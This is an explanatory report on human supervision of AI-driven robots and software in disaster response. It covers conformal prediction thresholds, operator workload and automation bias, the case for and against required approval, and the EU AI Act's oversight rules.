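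In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) estimated the probability of each answer by asking one language model the same question with 20 different sets of examples in the prompt and counting its answers. In some cases the model never chose the right answer, so its estimated probability was zero. The method also took 20 times as much computing. Different models can also share errors. Samani and Atkeson describe a chemistry study in which every language model underestimated the same quantity, so no reweighting of their predictions could remove the error.

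Comparing new images with the training data requires no labels. In the BRIGHT Challenge, the pixel values in images of both new disasters differed from those in the training set, and a program could have detected this before anyone labelled a building. But a check like this can also raise an alarm over a harmless change of season.

Language models add some understanding of context. The patrol robot that Oza and colleagues built uses one model to describe the camera image and another to judge the danger. It was 80% accurate, compared with 70% for a version that gave each type of object a fixed level of danger. The test had little more than 60 runs, so that difference could be due to chance. The robot also chose from a set list of hazard types and faced only one hazard at a time, so the result is little evidence of how it would handle new or combined hazards. The second model is also unlikely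 to identify a leaking pipe if the first model's description omits it.

### Conformal prediction and asking for help

None of these signals tells an operator how low a confidence score has to be before the robot should stop. Conformal prediction answers that question with a threshold calculated from past cases. In 2023, Ren and colleagues applied it to robots that take instructions through a language model. Their system, KnowNo, works as follows:

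1. The language model writes four possible next actions, and the software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
2. The model gives each option a confidence between 0 and 1.
3. The software compares these numbers with a threshold. People have set it beforehand by marking the right option in a collection of past cases.
4. The robot keeps every option that reaches the threshold. If exactly one remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person.

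The user chooses an acceptable error rate, ε. For each of the N past cases, the software calculates a score, which is 1 minus the model's confidence in the right option. It sorts the scores from smallest to largest and takes the one in this position:

> k = (N + 1) × (1 − ε), rounded up

The threshold is 1 minus that score. For a new case of the same kind, the probability that the kept options include the right one is at least 1 − ε.

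Suppose a team has 19 past cases and accepts an error rate of 10%. Then k = 20 × 0.9 = 18. The 18th smallest of 19 scores belongs to the case with the second-lowest confidence in the right option. If the lowest confidences were 0.08, 0.22 and 0.31, the threshold is 0.22. A commander now gives the robot one of two instructions:

| Option | "Check the building by the bridge" | "Check the school by the bridge" |
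|---|---|---|
| School | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| Warehouse | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| Clinic | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Garage | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Not listed | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Result | Two options remain, so the robot asks | One option remains, so the robot goes to the school |

The 90% figure comes from ranking the new case with the 19 old ones by the system's confidence in the right option. If the new case resembles the old ones, it is equally likely to fall in any of the 20 places. The right option misses the threshold only if the new case is in one of the two lowest places, which has a 2 in 20, or 10%, chance.

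This argument depends only on the order of the numbers, so it holds even for a badly calibrated model, although such a model leads to more questions. GPT-3.5, which was biased towards the last options on the list, met an 85% target but needed help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% for the main model in the study.

In a real kitchen with the same target, KnowNo chose the right action in 87% of trials and completed the task in 76%. Without any help, the robot chose correctly in 62% and completed the task in 51%. The completion rates are lower because the guarantee covers only the choice of action, not failures such as a gripper dropping the bowl, the camera failing to detect an object, or a person giving the wrong answer.

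The guarantee is also an average, so if 5 of 100 instructions involve a gas leak, the robot could get all 5 wrong and still meet a 90% target. And 19 cases are too few, because there is about an 8% chance that the threshold they produce gives a true success rate below 80%. Ren and colleagues used 400 cases, which took them 1.5 to 4 hours to label.

Later work has tried to reduce the number of questions, since a robot that asks for help at most steps is little better than a remote-controlled one. With a 95% target, the small model in *CoFineLLM* needed help at every step before extra training. Ordinary training on the same tasks cut this to 12.7% of steps, and training that also penalised unnecessary questions cut it to 9.7%, so most of the improvement came from the model getting better at the tasks.

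### When new cases stop resembling the old ones

Suppose a factory near the bridge leaks chlorine into the street outside the school. The robot should now wait for a hazardous-materials team, but waiting is not on its list of options. If the robot's prompt to the language model does not mention the gas, the confidences do not change, so the school still gets 0.90 and the robot drives off without asking. If the right option misses the threshold in four out of ten such cases, the true success rate is 60%, but the software still reports 90%.

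Changing the software can cause the same problem. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) concludes that changing a language model's settings at run time can invalidate the threshold even when the tasks stay the same. A team that switches from a cloud model to a smaller one when the link fails should therefore have a separate threshold ready for the smaller model.

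A system can sometimes meet its reliability target in scenes it was not calibrated on. Wang and colleagues calibrated their model on a simulated grid with keys, balls and boxes, then tested it on 80 tasks in a smaller grid with traffic cones, fire hydrants and cars. It succeeded in 98.1% of them, above the 95% target. However, the types of task were the same, and the mathematical guarantee no longer applied.

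Robust conformal prediction tries to restore a guarantee by adding an allowance for change. Rahaman and colleagues write it roughly like this for their simulated vehicle:

> safety margin = ordinary margin from past cases + extra margin for a shift of size r

A large r keeps the vehicle safe but makes it too cautious to make progress. To keep r small, the researchers trained a generative model to produce artificial past cases for different conditions. The vehicle measures how fast the obstacles move sideways, and the model then generates cases to match. With this method, the vehicle met its 90% target in all ten test environments and had almost no safety violations. Each planning step took less than half a second.

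The method needs to measure whatever has changed. Sideways speed was the right quantity to measure in that corridor because the researchers had designed the shift themselves. They had also trained the generative model on five of the ten environments, and most of the others lay between those five. When conditions are new, the method uses data from the most similar conditions it has, which may not help with a hazard unlike any of them. Rahaman and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can tell how large the shift is without some prior knowledge.

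A more direct fix is to recalibrate with cases from the disaster itself. The formula requires at least 9 labelled cases for a 90% target and 99 for a 99% target, but a stable result needs many more. Analysts could label a few hundred houses from drone images on the first day. A crew facing an unfamiliar chemical leak has no such cases, so a low error rate in earlier incidents is not a good reason to let the robot act without asking.

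## How people supervise field systems, and whether they should have to

Asking for help makes a robot safer only if the person who answers can recognise a mistake and correct it. To do this, a supervisor needs information about what the robot is doing, time to think, the skill to judge the robot's actions, the authority to overrule them, and working controls.

| What the supervisor needs | A situation where it is missing |
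|---|---|
| Information | A drone asks by text whether to drop a flotation device, but the link is too slow to send a picture of the victim |
| Time | The supervisor of Team CERBERUS received 30 gas reports in five minutes while directing other robots |
| Skill | The only employee of a small agency checks a draft plan for a kind of accident they have never handled |
| Authority | An analyst in the emergency operations centre notices a drone searching the wrong building but cannot give orders to its pilot |
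| A working control | The CERBERUS supervisor could not cancel ANYmal 1's command because the robot was out of contact |

Appointing someone as supervisor gives them only the authority to oversee a system. The agency must also provide the training, staffing, software and radio links they need to do it, and a disaster can take away most of that support within minutes.

### How many robots one person can handle

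The usual estimate of fan-out, the number of robots one person can supervise, depends on two durations. Neglect time is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long the operator must then spend on it before it can work alone again.

> robots per operator = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

Suppose each robot can search alone for 9 minutes and then needs 3 minutes of help. One operator can supervise 9 ÷ 3 + 1 = 4 robots, because while one robot works alone for 9 minutes, the operator can help each of the other three. If rubble cuts neglect time, the time a robot can work alone, to 3 minutes, one operator can supervise only 3 ÷ 3 + 1 = 2 robots. A team that had planned on one operator for four robots would then need a second.

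Four robots is an upper limit, because it assumes that the robots need help strictly in turn and that the operator never rests. Real robots get stuck at irregular intervals. If both times vary randomly around the same averages (following exponential distributions), a robot will wait about three minutes on average for the operator, which is as long as the help takes. The operator also has to work out what each robot has been doing. One extra minute for this raises interaction time to 4 minutes and lowers the limit to three robots. The formula also doesn't cover failures with a common cause, such as smoke that blocks every camera at once.

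Neglect time also doesn't count mistakes that nobody notices. A robot that drives steadily towards the wrong building seems to need no attention, so a long neglect time may mean either that the robot is reliable or that its operator has missed its errors.

Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, point out that the limit on how many robots one person can supervise varies so much with the task, the controls and the robots' behaviour that no single number fits all cases. They studied what happens when the number of drones changes, as when some fail or others join. In two online studies, 34 people watched seven-second clips of between 4 and 24 simulated drones in four colours. One drone vanished during each clip, and participants had to name its colour and rate their workload from 1 to 7.

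When the number of drones fell slightly from one clip to the next, people tended to rate their workload as high as or higher than when the number had stayed the same, as though the earlier effort lingered. This effect disappeared after a change of eight drones, but accuracy dropped if the number had risen and improved if it had fallen. The participants were members of the public doing an artificial task. Hunt and colleagues also note that software can do most such monitoring, and that operators would spend more of their time assigning tasks and dealing with new problems. Even so, the result is a reason to be careful about giving an operator eight more drones in the middle of a search.

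### One commander and a hundred robots

An operator can handle far more robots by directing them in groups instead of individually. DARPA's OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET) programme tested swarms of small drones and ground vehicles in mock towns at US military training sites. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) concludes that one person can supervise a swarm of that size.

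Researchers studied the two people who took turns commanding one team's swarm at the final exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021. The commander wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a model of the town, and chose tactics such as surveying a building. Software could choose the vehicles, which then planned their own routes. Adams told Oregon State University that the commander picks a play and makes small adjustments, like a quarterback in American football.

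An algorithm estimated the commander's workload every five seconds from measurements such as heart rate, breathing, posture and speech. Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377 (3.1%) were above the threshold for overload. The share was higher on 16 November, when important visitors were watching and the team had 91 real vehicles ready: 16% of estimates in the first 35 minutes showed overload, compared with 5% afterwards. The longest continuous overload, 3 minutes and 35 seconds, came while the commander was trying to work out which vehicles were still active and which needed new batteries. A rescue supervisor would have to do the same kind of work after something went wrong.

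One commander described feeling overloaded when they could not trust the software's choice of vehicles. In a shift that mixed real and simulated drones, the commander had to pick out the simulated ones by hand, knowing that a mistake could endanger the safety crew standing near the real ones. At another point, the position data fell at least half a minute behind, long enough for a drone travelling at 10 metres a second to cover 300 metres. "We were flying blind," the commander said, but the team kept assigning tasks.

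The 3.1% figure is also less certain than it looks. Commanding the swarm depended heavily on sight, but the headset could not track the commander's eyes, so the researchers estimated visual workload using an average from a model of one person supervising one drone. The noise meter kept failing, and speech data were missing from several shifts. Both commanders had been on the project for four years, so a firefighter with one week of training might find the job much harder.

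The vehicles had an easier task than a rescue robot would, because printed markers similar to QR codes stood in for people, bombs and clues. Adams and colleagues expect that more recognition errors could increase the workload. The team had found live video of little use outdoors because the images were poor and bandwidth was limited, so a commander could not have relied on it to check a doubtful sighting.

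The phrase "a single human" also leaves out the rest of the crew. Safety spotters watched the field, other people swapped batteries, and a team member told the commander which plan or tactic to launch. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes another team in the programme that divided the work into five roles. Its swarm commander followed the situation while the swarm operator directed the robots. An engineer monitored the network and the robots' condition, and a field operations officer ran the support staff. A fire service that planned for one person per hundred robots would hire far too few people.

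In the last shift, the two commanders shared the swarm and split their team's part of the town between them. The researchers measured only one commander's workload, and it never reached overload. That commander found the shared job easier, while the other found it harder because it required more talking. The trials are good evidence that a trained person with a crew can direct a hundred robots, but the workload figures don't show whether that person would notice when one of the robots was wrong.

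### Why supervisors miss mistakes

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), Robinette, Li and colleagues had a robot guide 26 people to a meeting room, and half of them saw it make obvious navigation mistakes. A smoke alarm then went off, artificial smoke filled the corridor, and the robot pointed towards an unfamiliar exit. All 26 followed it instead of leaving the way they had come in, including those who had seen it fail a few minutes earlier. However, the participants were trying to escape rather than supervising the robot, and some may have assumed that an experiment would not put them in real danger.

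More time helps people catch a model's errors. Domfeh and Dancy describe an experiment by Rastogi and colleagues in which people disagreed with a model's wrong predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. The task did not involve disasters, and even with 25 seconds people accepted about a third of the errors. Rastogi and colleagues proposed giving people more time when the model's confidence is low and less when it is high, which would save time on familiar cases. But a model can be highly confident about a kind of hazard that was not in its training data, so the policy would allow the least time for some of the most dangerous mistakes.

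The clearest evidence on whether experience protects people from wrong AI suggestions comes from medicine. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience were right about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right about 20% of the time and the most experienced about 46%. Experience made radiologists less likely to be misled, but didn't fully protect them. They also worked in quiet conditions, unlike a commander on the first night of a disaster.

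Supervisors can also be slow to take over. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, measured how long 26 drivers in a simulator took to resume control when the car asked them to. The median was about 4.6 seconds, or about 6.1 seconds if they had been reading. The slowest took more than 25 seconds. Nothing urgent was happening, so drivers would probably react faster in an emergency, though perhaps less well. If a drone pilot took 25 seconds to respond, a drone moving at 10 metres a second would travel 250 metres in that time.

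People who rarely do a job by hand may get worse at it. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced it. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after. The patients may have differed between the two periods, so loss of skill is only one possible explanation.

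Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, found that 16 airline pilots could still handle the aircraft fairly well but had more trouble keeping track of where they were and deciding what to do next without the automation. If the same applies to robot operators, they may keep the ability to steer but lose the habit of following the whole situation, which is what a supervisor needs most.

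SAPEA warns of similar effects from language models, including "moral deskilling" if people routinely pass hard choices to software, but it cites no measurements from crisis work. The risk is plausible in crisis work because disasters are rare, so crews that use automation in every incident would have to schedule exercises without it to keep their skills.

### The case for requiring a person

Supporters of required oversight can accept all of this and still argue, for example, that a person adds something the machine lacks in unfamiliar situations. In the chlorine leak example, a person who knows about the gas can stop the robot. Some simulations support this argument, since human checks clearly improved the results of LLM-CRF and Chen's swarm. People had useful information and enough time in both systems, so these results show what oversight can achieve under fairly good conditions.

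People also know things that no database contains. According to SAPEA, crisis monitoring often depends on informal sources and on what residents know about local weak points. A caretaker may know that families have been sleeping in a school gym, while the map lists the building as empty at night. SAPEA also finds that people are better than current AI at judging whether a source is reliable, especially when someone may be spreading false information deliberately. This argument depends on who the supervisor is, however, because an approver in an office 300 kilometres away may not know about the gym either.

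Another argument is that someone must answer for harm. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, build on two conditions proposed by philosophers. The first, tracking, requires the system's behaviour to change when the relevant human reasons change. If a commander starts to put rescuers' safety ahead of speed, the robot should take fewer risks. The second, tracing, requires at least one person who designs or works with the system to understand both what it can do and the moral importance of its effects. Investigators can then trace a harmful act back to someone who could have foreseen it.

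A commander could meet both of these conditions without approving every action, by setting sensible limits before a drone leaves and understanding how it behaves within them. A tired operator who clicks "approve" without understanding the recommendation would not meet either condition.

The remaining argument is about values. Suppose a crew can reach only one of two collapsed buildings in time. Ten people are trapped in the first, each with a 20% chance of surviving if the crew goes there. Three are trapped in the second, each with a 90% chance. The expected number of survivors is 2 in the first building and 2.7 in the second, so software that maximises survivors will choose the second. If the ten are small children and the three are very old, software that maximises years of life will choose the first. A third rule might draw lots to give everyone an equal chance.

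The arithmetic is simple, and more data would not settle which rule is right. SAPEA concludes that such choices should not go to an AI tool, because the values are hard to express formally and software cannot take part in the democratic debate that settles conflicts between them. This is a strong reason for people to choose the rule, but a weaker reason for a person to approve each use of it. A commander deciding at three in the morning may be less fair than a rule that the public and the emergency services discussed in advance.

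### The moral operational design domain

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues define a **moral operational design domain** as the set of situations in which the people and the machine together can act and may rightly do so, whereas an ordinary operational design domain covers only what a system can do. In their example, someone can use a hammer to injure another person, but its acceptable use is to drive nails.

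A search drone's domain is limited by both what it can do and what it should do. Following a swimmer is inside the domain because the drone can do it and should. Filming injured people's faces and streaming them to the press is outside because the drone can do it but should not. The drone should also tell an unconscious person from a dead one before a crew decides where to go, but its camera may be unable to, which would put that task outside too. A better camera could bring that task inside the domain, but no technical improvement would make it acceptable to stream the faces.

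To use the idea, a fire service would write down which actions a machine may take and around whom, and which decisions it must leave to people. Software could then enforce the rules that its sensors can check, such as "Do not drop anything within 20 metres of a boat." People would have to monitor rules that are much harder to automate, such as "Do not neglect the poorer side of the river", because the drone would need to know how the whole search is going and what counts as neglect.

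The paper's examples are automated cars and hiring software, not disasters, so it provides no evidence that the method would work in an emergency. It also leaves open who should draw the moral boundary, and firefighters, residents and a drone manufacturer might disagree about where it belongs. The concept is most useful for getting them to debate this before a disaster.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues set three further requirements. The people and the AI need compatible representations of the situation. The AI's actions must be clearly linked to people who know they are responsible. And a person's responsibility should match their ability and authority to control the system. The last requirement is the hardest for existing practice to meet, because an operator whose connection has failed, or who has five seconds to decide, has very little ability to control the system.

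### The case against

The simplest objection to required approval is that people can die while waiting for it. Suppose drones find 100 apparent swimmers in a flood. In 90 cases, a swimmer needs a flotation device. In the other 10, dropping one would be a mistake, and one of those drops would injure someone. An operator who reviews every case stops 7 of the 10 mistaken drops but also rejects 4 of the 90 correct ones.

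> Without approval: 90 swimmers get a device at once, and 1 person is injured
>
> With approval: 86 swimmers get a device after a delay, 4 get none, and on average 0.3 people are injured

Requiring approval prevents 0.7 injuries on average, but it leaves 4 swimmers without a device and makes 86 wait. With these invented numbers, it probably leads to more deaths, even though the operator is fairly good at the job. The result would reverse if a mistaken drop were as harmful as a mistaken fire.

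Overload makes the comparison worse. If an operator needs 45 seconds to judge an alert properly, 60 alerts take up 45 minutes of every hour. At 100 alerts an hour, the work takes 75 minutes, so either a queue builds up or the operator hurries. At 300 an hour, the operator has 12 seconds for each alert, close to the condition in which Rastogi's participants accepted about half of the wrong predictions. Someone reading the log later couldn't tell which alerts the operator had thought about before approving them.

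In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies and compared what they expect of people with research on what people do. He concludes that people mostly cannot perform the oversight assigned to them. Worse, he argues, the policies make faulty systems look acceptable. An agency can buy a tool it would otherwise have to reject, because a human will supposedly catch the errors. If somebody is then harmed, the agency and the vendor can blame that human.

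The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The OFFSET commander whose data was delayed could easily have become one. If a drone had hit someone during those minutes, investigators would have found that a trained commander with full authority had issued the order, but they would have had much more difficulty reconstructing the delay in the data.

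Green wants to shift the burden of proof to the institution rather than let machines act alone. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify the choice and show evidence that the proposed form of oversight works, and the public could then review that case. Without that evidence, the agency should not use the tool for that decision. This is a demanding standard for disaster response, since very few agencies have measured how often their staff catch a machine's mistakes.

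### The study behind the 39 percent

If machines decide better than people, adding a person could make the outcome worse. A headline from the hazard news site The Watchers, *Structured AI beats humans in disaster decision-making by 39%*, seems to support this. The figure comes from *Structured AI Decision-Making in Disaster Management* (Dcruz, Zolotas and colleagues, 2025).

They tested 61 people: 30 disaster volunteers, 19 victims and 12 "stakeholders" involved in rescue or relief. The researchers found them through social media and personal contacts, and 52 of the 61 were Indian. In a web app, participants worked through 421 scenarios of up to five questions each:

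1. Is this tweet, with its picture, informative about a disaster?
2. Which of four kinds of humanitarian information does it contain?
3. Does it show severe damage, or little or none?
4. Does this satellite image show major damage or no damage?
5. Does this drone image show a destroyed building or an undamaged one?

Participants could also ask for a different example. The "decisions" were labels, since nobody had to allocate crews, choose a route or order an evacuation.

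Five models trained on the same collections of images and tweets gave each possible answer a confidence score. Another program, which had learned by trial and reward, used those scores to choose the answer. The human participants did not see the scores. The software was right 88% of the time and the people 63.34%, a difference of about 25 percentage points, or 39% relative to the people's accuracy.

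Answers counted as correct if they matched the labels in the datasets, not what inspectors had found on the ground. Dcruz and colleagues describe the tweet labels as noisy. They had also merged categories in ways that a newcomer could hardly guess. Minor damage counted as "major damage" in the satellite images but as "no damage" in the drone images, so someone who judged it the same way in both would get one of them wrong. The models had learned these conventions from thousands of examples, while the people had only a short tutorial.

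Most of the software's advantage over people also came from the image models, not from the structured decision-making in the headline. A simple program that always took the answer with the highest confidence scored 82%, enough to account for about three quarters of the gap.

The paper's other main claim, that the structured system was 60.94% more stable, probably results from comparing single answers with averages over whole scenarios. The claim is based on standard deviations of 0.384 for the simple program and 0.15 for the structured one. Any series of single right-or-wrong answers that is right 82% of the time has a standard deviation of 0.384. Averages of five answers, each with an 88% chance of being right, have a standard deviation of about 0.145. The paper's scores are also inconsistent, because it reports a mean of 1.4 but a perfect score of 5 in 1,736 of 1,809 scenarios, which would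 make the mean at least 4.6.

Trained models may well sort pictures into a dataset's categories better than people with brief instructions do, and an agency could reasonably use them to sort thousands of posts. The study did not examine commanders' decisions. No participant worked with the software's advice, so the study also cannot show whether human oversight would have raised or lowered the 88%. Dcruz and colleagues don't recommend unsupervised use. They call checks for ethical and legal compliance essential, along with safety mechanisms for irreversible decisions.

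### Matching approval to harm

The best reply to the objections is to vary how closely people control a system's actions, rather than require approval for all of them or none. Control should be closer when a mistake could do more harm or when no one could undo it. The table applies this to some familiar tasks. The last column is a judgement, not a tested standard.

| Action | If the machine is wrong | Can people undo it? | Reasonable control |
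|---|---|---|---|
| Fly back to look again at a shape in the water | The drone wastes a minute of battery | Yes | None beyond the normal flight limits |
| List damaged houses for planners | An inspector makes a needless visit or misses a house | Usually | Check a sample, including houses marked undamaged |
| Drop a flotation device over open water | Someone may be hurt, but rarely | No | Act within limits, with a person able to cancel |
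| Send ambulances by another route | Patients wait longer | Only in part | A dispatcher approves |
| Mark a building as fully searched | Crews leave trapped people behind | Only if someone goes back in time | A search supervisor approves after checking a second source |
| Start a burn or open a gas valve | People may die | No | A person with a clear view approves at that moment |

This partly answers the objection about time, because the drone can help the swimmer without waiting. It also reduces overload, because the first two rows probably produce most of the alerts, and the operator can concentrate on the few actions that could kill people.

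Waiting can also cause irreversible harm. If a drone hovers for 30 seconds, the swimmer may drown in that time. An agency therefore has to compare the harm of a wrong action with the harm of a delay. For the flotation device, the delay is probably worse. For the valve, it depends on what happens if the valve stays shut, and the engineers at the plant may be the only people who know.

Harm also depends on the scene. Dropping a package that would be safe in an empty field is unsafe beside a school, so a list of actions is not enough. The limits also have to cover places, people nearby and the quality of the communications link, like the limits crews set before a robot leaves radio range. A drone can apply these limits only if it recognises the scene correctly.

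Agencies can measure how often operators approve alerts without checking them. Airport security software inserts images of fake weapons into X-ray scans to test whether screeners are paying attention. An operations centre could similarly plant wrong alerts during exercises and count how many the operators reject. If they catch 9 in 10 with 20 alerts an hour but only 4 in 10 with 100, the agency knows roughly how many alerts one person can handle. Agencies should not plant errors during real incidents, because a fake alert could divert a crew.

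The principle that Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues propose is a workable basis for assigning blame. The person who sets the limits is responsible for them, and the operator is responsible for approvals that they had the time and information to judge. If nobody could have judged an approval, whoever designed the job is responsible for it. Assigning blame this way requires records of what the operator could see at the time and how old the data were, as well as a log of clicks.

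### The missing evidence on levels of control

SAPEA found a lack of evidence on levels of control in crisis management, although there is plenty of such research on weapons, automated vehicles and health care. It also warns that more autonomy can lower performance if people lose track of the situation or stop coordinating with one another. Agencies therefore cannot assume that more human control is always safer or that more autonomy is always faster.

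The simulations of LLM-CRF and of Chen's swarm fill a small part of this gap by comparing human review with no review on particular tasks. Neither compares having a person approve each action with having a person watch the system and cancel actions when needed, which is the choice most agencies will face with drones. The participants also did not have to work with a failing radio link or after 20 hours awake.

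In a direct test, the same crews would repeat the same exercise under each level of control, with planted errors and interrupted links, while researchers counted the rescues, the harmful actions and the minutes lost. Telling a 90% success rate from an 80% one with reasonable confidence would take about 200 runs for each level of control. Few fire services could afford that many field exercises, so most runs would have to be in simulators, with a few outdoors to check whether the results hold in smoke and rubble.

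## Laws, standards and professional guidance on oversight

The European Union and the US government have made rules on human oversight of AI without waiting for that evidence, and standards bodies and professional groups have published their own documents. Laws are binding on those they name, while an agency has to follow a voluntary standard only if it adopts the standard or if a contract or regulator requires it. Guidance is not binding, but an agency that ignored it may have to explain why after an accident.

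### Which emergency systems the EU AI Act covers

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Most emergency software in this class qualifies through a list of uses in Annex III. Point 5(d) of the list, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, covers systems that classify emergency calls, triage emergency patients, set dispatch priorities, or dispatch police, firefighters or medical aid.

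The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission interprets the list. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The table shows some examples from the Commission's *Essential Services* page.

| What the software does | Draft classification |
|---|---|
| Ranks calls to 112, the European emergency number, by urgency | High-risk |
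| Listens to a call and helps the call-taker judge how severe the emergency is | High-risk |
| Transcribes a poor-quality call and picks out keywords | Not high-risk |
| Models how a wildfire may spread | Not high-risk |
| Predicts the spread and recommends where to send crews | High-risk |
| Prepares weather risk data before an emergency, for a commander who decides where to place crews | Exempt, because the task is preparatory |
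| Shows a commander where casualties are and their body temperature, using data from robots and drones | Exempt, because it does not rank the casualties |

Small changes to a product can change whether it counts as high-risk. Two of the call tools pick out keywords, but only one uses them to judge severity. The casualty display would probably lose its exemption if its maker added a column that sorted people by urgency. The robots in the DARPA Triage Challenge assigned evacuation priorities, so a European version would probably be high-risk too.

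A damage map like CLARKE's normally falls outside point 5(d), but it could still be high-risk under point 5(a), which covers decisions on essential public assistance. The draft treats software that flags doubtful benefit applications as high-risk, even when an official then takes over the case. A damage map would therefore probably be high-risk if an aid office used it to flag suspicious claims, but a planner could use the same map to choose survey routes without making it high-risk.

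The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that under the draft, human involvement does not affect a system's classification because it does not change the system's purpose, so vendors cannot avoid the high-risk class by adding an "approve" button. The preparatory exemption is slightly inconsistent with this, since the Commission's example mentions that analysts and the commander will confirm the result.

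The provider, usually the company that develops the system, first decides whether it is high-risk, and national authorities supervise that decision. According to the European Commission, the classification depends on the system's intended purpose as described in its manuals, advertisements and technical documents. If a company presents a chatbot as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the chatbot may count as high-risk. An agency can also legally become a provider by changing a system's purpose. For example, a control room that set up a general-purpose language model to rank its calls would take on the provider's duties, which few control rooms have the staff to meet.

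SAPEA reads the Act more broadly in one example, a French company that analysed satellite and sensor data for early warning and damage assessment during the 2021 floods in Germany. It concludes that such a company would now have to meet the high-risk requirements. But elsewhere in the same review, SAPEA notes that Annex III includes general warning or situational-awareness tools only if they affect dispatch or public benefits. The Commission's later draft supports this narrower reading.

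The Act does not apply to AI that member states use for military or national security purposes, so a government that treated a chemical attack as a defence matter could use a triage tool without meeting the Act's requirements. SAPEA wants careful oversight of this exemption because it could otherwise extend to ordinary civil protection.

The Act's transparency rules may still apply to systems outside the high-risk class. These rules have applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. Under Article 50, people must generally be able to tell that they are talking to an AI system. An agency that publishes AI-written text on a matter of public interest must also disclose that AI wrote it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. An official who checks an AI-drafted evacuation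 alert and takes editorial responsibility for it can therefore send it without a label, although the article does not require the alert to be correct.

### What Article 14 says about autonomy

According to SAPEA, the Act "explicitly prohibits" human-out-of-the-loop systems for high-risk uses, and SAPEA cites Article 14. The article contains no such prohibition. Its current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The people assigned to this must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

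- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- interrupt the system, so that it comes to a halt in a safe state.

None of these five requires a person to approve each action, and a supervisor on the loop could do them all. The same article sets a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from their face or another physical feature, but not for dispatch or triage. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for police and border control.

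SAPEA describes the practical effect more accurately. If nobody can monitor or stop a high-risk system while it runs, its provider can hardly claim that people can oversee it effectively. A system that works alone for most of the night, but that a duty officer can check and switch off, is harder to judge. Many engineers would call this arrangement "out of the loop". But Article 14 requires only that oversight match the system's risks, autonomy and context, so a provider could argue that an occasional check is enough for a low-risk task.

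Recital 73, in the Act's introductory text, calls, where appropriate, for built-in limits that the system cannot override and for overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, according to the excerpt published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. A recital guides interpretation but imposes no duty by itself. But Article 26 obliges the organisation using a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with those qualities and to support them.

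These provisions cover most of what a supervisor needs, including information, skill, authority and a working control, but they don't set a minimum time for a decision or a maximum number of alerts per person. An agency could give a well-trained operator 300 alerts an hour and cite a stop button as evidence of oversight. A regulator or court would have to decide, probably after something had gone wrong, whether that oversight was "effective".

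### When the rules apply and who checks

In July 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk rules. The amending regulation appeared on 24 July and took effect three days later, according to the law firm Cooley. The dates now in force are:

| Systems | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, including calls, dispatch and triage | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as some machines | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
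| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 | 2 August 2030 |

Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* also gives the last date. Because of that date, a control room that already ranks its calls with software may be able to keep using it for more than three years before the software has to meet Article 14, provided nobody significantly changes its design.

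Before selling a new system for emergency calls or dispatch, the provider has to write technical documentation and assess whether the system complies with the rules. The provider does this assessment itself, without an outside examiner. It also has to keep the documentation up to date. National authorities can later ask for the documentation and act against a system that breaks the rules.

Providers who follow the EU's harmonised standards are presumed to comply with the parts of the AI Act that those standards cover. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard for providers, on quality management, in October 2026, and the rest were still in development. Europe therefore has no agreed test yet of whether people can effectively oversee a dispatch system.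 A good test would count how many deliberately planted errors operators caught, as well as check that the screen has a stop button.

AI in a robot can also be high-risk through product law. According to the European Commission's draft, two conditions must hold: the AI is a safety component or is itself a regulated product, and the relevant law requires an outside body to assess the product. AI counts as a safety component if its maker intends it to prevent harm, or if its failure would endanger people or property. The Commission gives the example of software that makes a gas appliance burn more efficiently, which would be a safety component if a fault could cause an explosion, even though saving energy is not a safety function.

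By the same reasoning, a route planner meant only to save a robot's battery could be a safety component if a fault might send the robot into a crowd. The planner would be high-risk only if an outside body also had to assess the robot. For aviation products such as drones, the AI Act leaves the detailed requirements to aviation law, so Article 14 does not apply to a drone's flight software just because it keeps the aircraft safe.

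### US rules for federal agencies and drones

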